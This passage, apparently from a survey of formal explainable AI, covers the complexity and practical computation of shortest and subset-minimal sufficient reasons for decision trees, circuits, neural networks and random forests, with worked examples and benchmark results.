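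For a decision tree, each check is still fast. Every leaf of the instance's class whose path agrees with the fixed features adds $2^{-u}$ to the probability, where $u$ is the number of free features on the path. With $x_1$ fixed, three leaves contribute $\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac14 = 0.625$. We can therefore find a locally minimal reason in polynomial time. Izza and colleagues extend this to other classifiers for which counting completions is easy, such as OBDDs and d-DNNFs. They report that the locally minimal reasons they computed were nearly always subset-minimal too, so cases like the stuck example may be unusual in practice.

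We can also start the deletion from an ordinary subset-minimal reason, so the result is never longer than that reason. In one of the paper's examples, deletion turns a two-feature reason into a shorter one that still gives the decision with probability 15/16.

### Both kinds of minimality become hard for trees

The stuck example reflects a real difficulty. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal $\delta$-sufficient reason for every decision tree, instance and threshold. Finding a shortest one is also hard for every fixed $\delta$ above 0. The result for subset-minimal reasons is weaker because it treats the threshold as part of the input. Arenas and colleagues left open whether finding a subset-minimal reason is hard for any fixed $\delta$ below 1.

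Their proof for subset-minimal reasons uses a problem about clauses. We get a list of clauses with at most two conditions each, and some variables with fixed values. The other variables are random. Can we free some of the fixed variables without lowering the expected number of true clauses? For example, take these six clauses, in which two appear twice:

$$\neg a \lor b, \quad \neg a \lor b, \quad a \lor \neg b, \quad a \lor \neg b, \quad \neg a, \quad \neg b$$

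With $a$ and $b$ both fixed to on, four clauses are true. If we free one variable, the expected number of true clauses falls to 3.5. If we free both, it is 4 again. In general, we may have to free a large group of variables together, because freeing them one at a time, in any order, may lower the expected number along the way. Arenas and colleagues prove by a reduction from the clique problem that finding such a group is NP-hard.

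The proof then uses a tree whose probability of answering yes is the expected number of true clauses divided by the number of clauses. Deciding whether some smaller set does at least as well is therefore NP-hard for trees. The proof needs one more construction because an algorithm for subset-minimal reasons may return any minimal set, and the answer to the decision problem must be readable from whichever set it returns.

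For Boolean circuits, allowing exceptions probably makes the problem even harder. Kozachinskiy reports a 2021 result by Wäldchen and colleagues that, for every $\delta$ with $\frac{1}{2} \le \delta < 1$, deciding whether a circuit has a $\delta$-sufficient reason with at most $k$ features is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete. This class consists of the problems solvable in NP with a perfect solver for questions such as whether a circuit outputs yes on more than half of its inputs. It contains $\Sigma_2^p$, the class for $\delta = 1$, and is probably larger. One counterexample is no longer enough to rule out a set of features, because we have to count how many counterexamples there are.

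### Trees for which the problem is easier

Arenas and colleagues identify two restrictions that make the problem easier. One limits how many features different parts of the tree share. Each node has a count of the features that the tree tests both in the subtree below that node and outside that subtree, and the tree's split number is the largest such count. If the split number is at most some constant $c$, we can find a shortest δ-sufficient reason, which is also subset-minimal, in polynomial time.

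The algorithm works upward from the leaves. At each node, for every choice of which shared features to fix and every limit on the number of fixed features, it stores the highest probability of the instance's decision that the subtree can reach. This is the value for the branch the instance takes if the node's own feature is fixed, and the average over both branches if it is free. The branches share at most $c$ features and can influence each other only through them, so each node needs at most $2^c$ entries per limit.

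This also gives a new tractable case for ordinary shortest reasons, since they correspond to $\delta = 1$. The earlier tree, which tests $x_2, \dots, x_n$ in a chain and then $x_1$ in each branch, has split number 1 for every $n$ because only $x_1$ occurs in more than one place. In the hard trees built from hitting set problems, the same elements appear in many branches, so the split number can grow with the number of elements.

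The other restriction is monotonicity. Suppose a monotone classifier outputs yes. Fixing a feature that is on can't lower the probability of a yes, and fixing one that is off can't raise it. So we can first delete all the features that are off. Among the remaining ones, adding a feature never lowers the probability, so the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason as it does at $\delta = 1$. We also need to count the completions classified as yes, which is easy for trees and FBDDs but, as we saw, not for linear classifiers.

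Arenas and colleagues say that monotonicity can't make shortest reasons easy to compute at $\delta = 1$, because the original hardness proof uses only monotone trees. I think this is a mistake. In the earlier four-vertex example of that proof, the tree outputs yes if only $v_3$ is on, because it leaves the chain at $v_4$ and then tests $v_3$. If we also turn on $v_4$, it leaves the chain at $v_2$, tests $v_1$, which is off, and outputs no, so the tree isn't monotone. For monotone trees, the minimum-weight path gives a shortest reason in linear time at $\delta = 1$. That method doesn't apply to thresholds below 1, and their paper leaves the complexity open there.

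### Even rough approximations are out of reach

The greedy algorithm's logarithmic guarantee for trees depends on the hitting-set description, which we lose when $\delta$ is below 1. Kozachinskiy proves that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell these two cases apart for a tree with $n$ features:

- some $(1-\varepsilon)$-sufficient reason has at most $n^{\varepsilon}$ features
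- no $\varepsilon$-sufficient reason has fewer than $n - n^{\varepsilon}$ features

The proof assumes that Boolean satisfiability can't be solved in quasi-polynomial time, such as $n^{\log n}$. For example, let $\varepsilon = \tfrac14$ and $n = 10{,}000$. In one case, ten features guarantee the decision with probability 75%, while in the other, no set of fewer than 9,990 features guarantees it with even 25%. So even an algorithm that aims for a much lower probability than the best short reason achieves isn't guaranteed to find a short reason.

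Kozachinskiy starts from a different problem, that of choosing which features of a decision tree to fix as "on" to make a yes as likely as possible. He proves that it is hard to distinguish trees where some choice makes a yes almost certain from trees where every choice leaves a yes very unlikely. He then adds many new features and changes the classifier so that it also answers yes if all the new features are on.

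Suppose the original tree has 7 features and we add 10,000. The answer is yes when every feature is on. If a good choice exists in the original tree, fixing at most 7 features makes a yes almost certain. If not, a reason must use the new features, and each one we leave free halves the probability that all of them are on. To reach a probability of 25%, we can leave at most two free, so the reason has at least 9,998 features.

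We still have to show that the problem about the original tree is hard. For circuits, we can start from satisfiability and replace each variable of a formula with the AND of many new features. Fixing all these features to on makes the variable true, and leaving them free makes it almost certainly false. Wäldchen and colleagues used this idea to prove the same gap for circuits, assuming only P ≠ NP. For trees, satisfiability is easy, so Kozachinskiy starts from a version of the hitting set problem in which each set must contain exactly one chosen element. This gives only a small difference in probability between the two cases. He widens it by running many independent copies of the tree one after another. The combined tree is quasi-polynomially large, so he needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

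### Reasons that work for every input

So far, each reason has explained a single decision. In 2024, Bassan and colleagues studied global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that are sufficient for every input. Such a set specifies only the features, not their values. Whatever values an input has on those features, they determine its class.

A global sufficient reason must hold for every input, which is a much stronger demand than holding for one. Suppose $S$ and $T$ are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs agree on $S \cap T$. We can turn one input into the other by first changing only features outside $S$, then only features outside $T$. Neither step changes the class, so $S \cap T$ is also a global sufficient reason. There is therefore exactly one subset-minimal global reason, and it is also the shortest. The deletion algorithm finds it regardless of the order in which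 it tries to remove features.

A feature belongs to the global reason exactly when changing that feature alone changes the class of at least one input. In the admissions example, all four features meet this condition, so the global reason is the full list. This is a weakness of the notion, because most classifiers use nearly all of their features for some input.

For a decision tree, finding the global reason is also a hitting set problem, but an easy one. For every pair of leaves with different classes, the reason must contain a feature on which the two paths disagree. If the paths disagree on several features, we can take an input for each leaf such that the inputs differ only on these features, and change them one by one. At some step the class changes, so the feature changed at that step must be in the global reason. We therefore only need to collect the features that are the only difference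 between the paths to two leaves with different classes.

Bassan and colleagues compare the complexity for single decisions and for all inputs:

| Classifier | Shortest reason for one decision | Shortest reason for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | polynomial | coNP-complete |

For a network, one call to a verifier per feature is enough to find the global reason.

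For linear classifiers, by contrast, a shortest reason is harder to find when it must hold for every input. For one instance, we can rank the features by importance, but for all inputs we have to find out whether each feature ever changes the decision, which can depend on exact sums. Suppose all weights are whole numbers and one feature has weight 1. That feature can change the decision only if some of the other weights add up to exactly one less than the threshold. If the other weights are 6, 10 and 14, it can do so when the threshold is 17, because $6 + 10 = 16$, but not when the threshold is 16. With many large weights, checking this is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

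### Reasons that work for most inputs

In 2026, Bassan and colleagues combined the two changes. A global δ-sufficient reason is a set $S$ for which

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \Pr_z\big[M(z) = M(x) \mid z \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on } S\big] \Big] \ge \delta$$

In other words, if we draw a random input and then another that agrees with it on $S$, they get the same class with probability at least $\delta$. Surprisingly, adding a feature can never lower this number. With two classes, consider all inputs that share certain values on $S$, and let $p$ be the fraction that get a yes. Two random members of this group get the same class with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If another feature splits the group into parts with weights $w$ and $1-w$ and yes-fractions $p_1$ and $p_0$, the average probability rises by

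$$2\,w(1-w)(p_1 - p_0)^2 \ge 0$$

The classifier with four features shows the difference:

| Features fixed | All-on instance keeps its decision | Two inputs that agree get the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6875 | 0.570 |
| $x_1$ | 0.625 | 0.578 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.75 | 0.656 |

The deletion algorithm therefore works again and finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time whenever we can compute $v$ in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues show that we can do this for decision trees with independent features, by going through pairs of leaves. We can also do it for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the inputs come from a fixed dataset, because we then only have to compare pairs of rows. The minimal set is no longer unique, though, and their paper shows that the majority classifier can have exponentially many.

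These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. The probability is an average over inputs, so it can be high even when a set of features doesn't explain rare decisions. If a classifier answers yes for one input in 1,000, the empty set has $v = 0.998$, but it doesn't explain the yes. With a fixed dataset, any set of features that distinguishes all the rows has $v = 1$ for any classifier. If a dataset has 1,000 rows of random yes/no values, a given set of 25 features distinguishes all the rows about 98% of the time.

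For shortest global reasons, the 2026 paper gives approximation guarantees based on how much each feature adds to $v$. If the features are independent, fixing more of them never reduces how much another one adds, a property called supermodularity. In the table, $x_1$ adds 0.008 to the empty set, and $x_2$ then adds 0.078. Supermodularity can fail when features are correlated. If the class is the value of $x_1$, and $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$, then $x_2$ adds to $v$ on its own but adds nothing once $x_1$ is fixed.

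A global contrastive set is a set of features that, when redrawn, change the decision often enough on average. For these sets, the returns from adding features diminish rather than increase, so a greedy algorithm that adds one feature at a time comes within a factor of $O(\ln |D|)$ of the shortest set, where $|D|$ is the number of rows in the dataset. For sufficient reasons, the factor has an additional term that depends on how sharply the returns increase. Bassan and colleagues call these factors constant because the dataset is fixed.

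I think the conditions make this much less useful than it sounds. The theorems require a fixed dataset and independent features. If $n$ yes/no features all vary in the dataset and are exactly independent, every combination of values must occur, so the dataset has at least $2^n$ rows. Then $\ln |D|$ is at least $0.69n$, and a guarantee of that size is of little use for sets with at most $n$ features.

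For single inputs, however, the 2026 paper proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every neural network or tree ensemble with a fixed dataset, and none approximates a shortest one within any bounded factor. Both results hold even if the dataset has only one row. In the proof for subset-minimal reasons, that row has every feature off, and the instance has every feature on. The network outputs yes if a given formula is true or every feature is on. A set smaller than the whole instance is sufficient only if turning on exactly its features makes the formula true, so finding one solves Boolean satisfiability.

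This proof copies the free features from the row even when the row disagrees with the instance on the fixed ones. The polynomial-time algorithm for global reasons compares only rows that agree on the fixed features. Because the two results use different definitions, the contrast between them is less direct than it looks. For decision trees with independent, uniformly distributed features, the definitions match, and a subset-minimal reason is easy to find for the average over all inputs but hard to find for a single input.

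## How are shortest reasons computed in practice, and how well does it work?

Three exact methods for finding shortest reasons are in use. All three can take exponential time, but they usually finish in well under a second on decision trees learned from real data. On random forests and neural networks, they often don't finish.

### Searching with a limit on length

Darwiche and Ji search the complete reason, the formula whose prime implicants are the subset-minimal reasons. They look for sufficient sets of at most $k$ features, starting with $k = 0$ and raising $k$ by one until they find a set. That value of $k$ is the length of a shortest reason.

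For a given $k$, the algorithm starts at the top of the formula with a budget of $k$ features and works downwards:

- A feature costs 1, or nothing if we have already chosen it.
- At an OR gate, one true input is enough, so we collect the affordable sets for each input. If the features chosen so far already make an input true, we add nothing.
- At an AND gate, we list every affordable way to make the first input true. For each one, we try to make the remaining inputs true with what is left of the budget.

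The complete reason for the rejected applicant was

$$\text{interview} \land (\text{SAT} \lor \text{essay}) \land (\text{GPA} \lor \text{essay})$$

With $k = 0$, we can't choose the interview. With $k = 1$, we can, but we have no features left for the second part. With $k = 2$, we choose the interview and have one feature left. If we choose the SAT score, we have none left for the third part. If we choose the essay, the third part is already true, so we get {essay, interview}.

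The swapped rule from the section on decision graphs gave 3 for this formula because it counted the essay twice. This algorithm avoids that mistake by recording which features it has chosen. It may have to store a great many combinations, but the budget limits the number. With $k = 2$, for example, the algorithm never builds the longer reason {SAT, GPA, interview}. It also stores its results, and can reuse those computed for a larger budget by dropping the sets that are too long for the current one.

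### Leaving as many features free as possible

For a decision tree, we can instead give the whole problem to a MaxSAT solver. A Partial MaxSAT problem has hard clauses, which must all be true, and soft clauses, of which as many as possible should be true. Audemard and colleagues translate a tree and an instance as follows:

1. For each feature, a yes/no variable says whether we keep the instance's value.
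2. For each leaf of another class, a hard clause says that we keep at least one feature on which the path to that leaf disagrees with the instance.
3. For each feature, a soft clause says that we don't keep it.

The hard clauses make the set sufficient, and the soft clauses make it as small as possible. The earlier admissions tree has three leaves that admit people, so there are three hard clauses: "interview", "essay or SAT" and "essay or GPA". The solver can satisfy at most two of the four soft clauses, which it does by freeing the SAT score and the GPA and keeping the essay and the interview.

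To find another shortest reason, we add a hard clause that rules out the first one and a constraint that fixes the length. We repeat this until the solver finds no further solution.

PyXAI, CRIL's explanation software, can compute both subset-minimal and shortest reasons for a tree. Its documentation page *Sufficient Reasons* gives an example in which a tree with 574 nodes predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One defendant's classification has 15 subset-minimal reasons. The software finds one with four conditions, and the shortest reason also has four. When the software translates the subset-minimal reason it found into features, it prints only three conditions, presumably because two of the four are thresholds for the number of prior offences.

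### Proposing a set and looking for a counterexample

The MaxSAT translation needs a complete list of the sets to hit. A tree provides one, but a neural network can have far too many contrastive sets to list. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore collect sets only as they need them:

1. Start with an empty list of sets to hit.
2. Find a minimum hitting set for the list. This is the candidate.
3. Check whether the candidate is sufficient. If it is, return it.
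4. Otherwise, the check produces a counterexample, an input that agrees with the instance on the candidate but gets another decision. Add the set of features on which it differs from the instance to the list, and go back to step 2.

Here is one possible run for the rejected applicant:

| Candidate | Changes that get the applicant in | New set to hit |
|---|---|---|
| no features | better SAT score, passed essay | {SAT, essay} |
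| {SAT} | high GPA, passed essay | {GPA, essay} |
| {essay} | passed interview | {interview} |
| {essay, interview} | none | |

The last candidate is a shortest reason. Every sufficient set has to hit all the sets on the list, since otherwise one of the counterexamples would agree with the input on every feature in it. No sufficient set can therefore be smaller than a minimum hitting set for the list, and the last candidate is a minimum hitting set that is also sufficient.

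The loop also has to end, because there are only finitely many sets of features and no set is added twice. Each failed candidate hits all the earlier sets but misses the new one, so the new set differs from them all.

In this run, every counterexample happened to give a contrastive set. A less helpful first counterexample might change all four features, and from it we would learn only that the empty set is not sufficient. We can often shorten the set of changed features by restoring the applicant's values one at a time for as long as the applicant still gets in, which only requires running the classifier.

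The loop works for any classifier for which we can check sufficiency. Each round requires solving two hard problems, finding a hitting set and checking sufficiency, and the number of rounds can be exponential. The deletion algorithm needs only one check per feature.

### Listing all the shortest reasons

Darwiche and Ji tested their algorithm on ten decision trees learned from data and five decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks. They used up to 1,000 instances per tree or graph, 13,963 in total, with a limit of 60 seconds per instance. Their algorithm listed all the shortest reasons for all but 37 instances. A standard algorithm that lists all the subset-minimal reasons timed out on 2,222.

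| Benchmark | Nodes | Features | Subset-minimal reasons | Shortest reasons | Timeouts, all subset-minimal | Timeouts, all shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (tree) | 4,365 | 477 | 1,833.3 | 5.5 | 622 | 1 |
| gisette (tree) | 231 | 111 | 3,288.4 | 95.5 | 486 | 0 |
| ohscal.wc (tree) | 1,761 | 582 | 787.1 | 86.2 | 225 | 21 |
| mooring (graph) | 14,468 | 22 | 145.4 | 20.9 | 14 | 7 |
| math-skills (graph) | 3,693,629 | 46 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 26 | 0 |

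The average numbers of reasons cover only the instances that both algorithms finished. For MNIST, this leaves out the 622 instances that had too many subset-minimal reasons to list in a minute, so the true average is probably much higher than 1,833.3. On the remaining instances, listing the shortest reasons took 0.02 seconds on average, and listing all the subset-minimal ones took 4.6 seconds.

The experiment compares listing shortest reasons with listing subset-minimal ones, and the second list is much longer, so the results don't show that shortest reasons are easier to compute. The deletion algorithm finds a single subset-minimal reason in polynomial time, but Darwiche and Ji did not include it in the experiment. The table gives the number of reasons but not their lengths, so we can't tell from it how much shorter the shortest reasons are.

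The search for shortest reasons was slower on average than the other algorithm on six of the 15 benchmarks. Five of these were easy for both algorithms. For example, both took less than a millisecond on a small tree for the Adult dataset, which is about people's incomes. The sixth was the mooring graph, where the search for shortest reasons took 4.0 seconds on average and the other algorithm took 2.4, although the search for shortest reasons timed out on fewer instances.

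The results for the graphs may also be too optimistic. Darwiche and Ji had no data for the graphs, so they used random instances. On the trees, random instances were much easier than instances from the test data.

### How much shorter is a shortest reason?

Audemard and colleagues measured the lengths directly. They trained ten decision trees on each of 90 datasets, with no limit on depth, and chose up to 100 test instances per tree. For each instance, they computed one subset-minimal reason with the deletion algorithm and one shortest reason with a MaxSAT solver. Here are the medians for five of the datasets:

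| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Yes/no features | Length, subset-minimal | Length, shortest | Features in every reason | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recidivism | 13,829 | 148 | 14 | 13 | 6 | 54 |
| Adult | 12,934 | 2,975 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 201 |
| compas | 1,230 | 46 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| farm-ads | 545 | 265 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 59 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 540 | 268 | 22 | 22 | 9 | 61 |

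(The numbers of nodes and yes/no features are averages over the ten trees.)

Audemard and colleagues report reason lengths for twelve datasets. The median lengths under the two methods differ only for recidivism, and only by one feature. The longest reasons are equally long under both methods in all twelve datasets. Equal medians rule out a large typical difference, although the two reasons may still differ in length for some instances.

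The deletion algorithm had an advantage here because it started with the features on the instance's path, leaving out most of the others. For Adult, the path contains only a small part of the nearly 3,000 yes/no features that a reason may use.

The shortest reasons were also quick to compute. The median time to list all of them exceeded one second on only two of the 90 datasets, Adult and bank marketing. This excludes instances with more than 10,000 shortest reasons, which occurred in three datasets. Finding just one can't take longer, since it is the first step of making the list. So for trees like these, there is little reason to avoid the exact method, though its benefit is also small.

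For neural networks, the gain is larger but requires more computation. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features. To check whether a set is sufficient, they translated the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron has a yes/no variable that indicates whether its sum is negative, in which case the neuron outputs 0. Once these variables are fixed, the rest of the network is linear.

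They gave each method 30 minutes to explain every instance in a dataset. The loop for shortest reasons finished on nine of the twelve:

| Dataset | Features | Average length, subset-minimal | Average length, shortest | Seconds, subset-minimal | Seconds, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
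| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

On average over the nine datasets, the shortest reason had 0.8 fewer features than the subset-minimal one. The largest difference was two features, for hepatitis, where computing the shortest reason took 48 times as long. Ignatiev and colleagues doubt that the shorter reasons are worth the extra time.

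The reported averages make the difference in size between subset-minimal and shortest reasons look larger than it is. Subset-minimal reasons contain 60.5% of the features on average across all twelve datasets, while shortest reasons contain 52.6% across only the nine datasets that both methods finished. On those nine, subset-minimal reasons contain 58.2%.

The time limit applied to a whole dataset, so the three failures don't mean that any single instance was too hard to solve. The largest dataset had 691 instances, so an average of 2.7 seconds per instance would have exceeded the limit.

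The choice of classifier can affect the length of a reason more than the choice between shortest and subset-minimal reasons. With Shih and colleagues' classifier for members of Congress, a shortest reason for one Republican's record contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on the same task and found subset-minimal reasons with three to five votes for that record. Because these reasons explain different classifiers, their lengths don't show that either method of explanation is better.

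### Images, text and random forests

The exact loop becomes impractical well before networks reach a realistic size. Ignatiev and colleagues also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, using images of 784 pixels each. Finding a subset-minimal reason took 53 seconds on average, and the reason contained about 500 pixels. The loop did not find a shortest reason for any image within an hour.

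Later work on networks mostly gives up part of the guarantee. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) still computes optimal explanations for text models, while *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) computes approximately minimal ones. "Robust" usually means that the free features may change only slightly. For example, in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), a set is sufficient if changing the free features never changes the classification while the input stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. A neural-network verifier checks this, and the deletion algorithm then finds a subset-minimal reason.

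Reasons of this kind can be very short just because $\epsilon$ is small. If it is small enough, no permitted change affects the decision, and the empty set is sufficient. We therefore can't compare the lengths of these reasons with those of reasons that allow the free features to take any value, or with each other if $\epsilon$ differs.

The verifier may also fail to reach an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore sorts features into three groups: those the verifier has shown we can free, those for which it has a counterexample, and those for which it can't decide. The explanation consists of the last two groups. It still guarantees the decision, but some of the undecided features may be unnecessary, so a weaker verifier can lead to a longer explanation.

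Restricting the network helps more. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of several small networks. As we saw, such models are easy to explain if each small network uses a single feature, but not if the small networks may use two. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) considers both shortest and subset-minimal reasons for neural additive models, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models whose small networks use several features together.

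The second of these papers tests its method on 9,769 instances of the Adult dataset. The method explained 9,665 of them, with a median time of 18 seconds. VeriX+, an existing method that uses a verifier and greedy deletion, explained 7,562 within the same time limit and took a median of 332 seconds on those. The average explanation contained about a quarter of the features with either method (25.7% and 25.5%), although the two averages cover different instances.

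Neither method guarantees a shortest reason. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* compares its own method with two exact ones: trying all feature sets in order of size, and a hitting-set method that uses a MaxSAT solver. Where the exact methods finished, its explanations were close to the shortest possible length. But the exact methods could handle only datasets with few features, so this is weak evidence about datasets with more features.

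The results for random forests are even worse. Audemard and colleagues tried to find shortest reasons for up to 250 instances from each of 15 datasets, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. They succeeded for only ten instances, all from the compas dataset.

They had more success with shortest majoritary reasons, which have to be sufficient for more than half of the trees. A single MaxSAT problem can express this condition, with an extra variable for each tree that indicates whether it belongs to the chosen majority. The solver found shortest majoritary reasons for a forest of 25 trees that predicts whether students get jobs, but failed on a forest of 85 trees that distinguishes the digits 4 and 9.

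For the larger forest, they used a solver that reports progressively shorter sets until time runs out. After only ten seconds, its sets were clearly shorter than the subset-minimal reasons they had computed, even though subset-minimal reasons have to be sufficient only for the forest as a whole. A subset-minimal reason can be far from the shortest, and these contained several hundred features each, which left much more room for shortening than in the single trees.

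### Why learned trees are easier than the worst case

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. The hardness proof builds its trees from arbitrary hitting set problems, but the hitting set problems that come from learned trees tend to be small and simple.

On Adult, a tree with 12,934 nodes has about 6,500 leaves, but the median number of contrastive sets is only 201, because most leaves of another class give sets that contain a smaller one. The contrastive sets are short, with a median of four features. If a feature occurs in every reason, it forms a contrastive set by itself, so the solver can keep that feature without any search. This typically determines seven of the 16 features in a shortest reason for Adult, and 16 of 20 for farm-ads.

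This also helps explain why the deletion algorithm does so well on trees. It always keeps the features that every reason contains, so only its choice among the other features can make its answer longer than necessary.

In small, shallow trees, even listing every subset-minimal reason is easy, and we can then pick the shortest. Huang and colleagues listed all the subset-minimal reasons and all the contrastive sets for trees of depth at most six on 34 datasets. The slowest instance took less than a tenth of a second.

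The number of subset-minimal reasons also depends on how the tree is trained. Darwiche and Ji used a pruned tree for the Adult dataset with 726 nodes and 13 features, where instances have 2.8 subset-minimal reasons on average. Audemard and colleagues used much larger trees with a yes/no feature for each threshold, where one instance from the same dataset has more than $10^{25}$.

Size alone is a poor predictor of which cases are slow. Darwiche and Ji's largest graph has 3.7 million nodes and caused no timeouts in the search for shortest reasons, while the mooring graph, with 14,468 nodes and only 22 features, caused seven. Of the other 30 timeouts, 21 were on the ohscal.wc tree, one was on MNIST and eight were on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Some of these instances may have too many shortest reasons to list in a minute, even if finding one is easy.

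When a shortest reason is slow to find, the delay often comes from proving that nothing shorter exists. Audemard and colleagues observed this with their forests. Their solver repeatedly looks for a set that leaves one more feature free than the last, and the slowest step is often the final one, when no such set exists. Someone who stops the solver during that step may already have a shortest reason without knowing it.

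If we stop the hitting-set loop early, we have no sufficient set, but the length of the last candidate is a lower bound on the length of every reason. We can combine this bound with the result of the deletion algorithm. If deletion gives a reason with 11 features and the loop's last candidate had 9, a shortest reason has between 9 and 11 features, and the user can decide whether saving at most two features is worth a longer wait.
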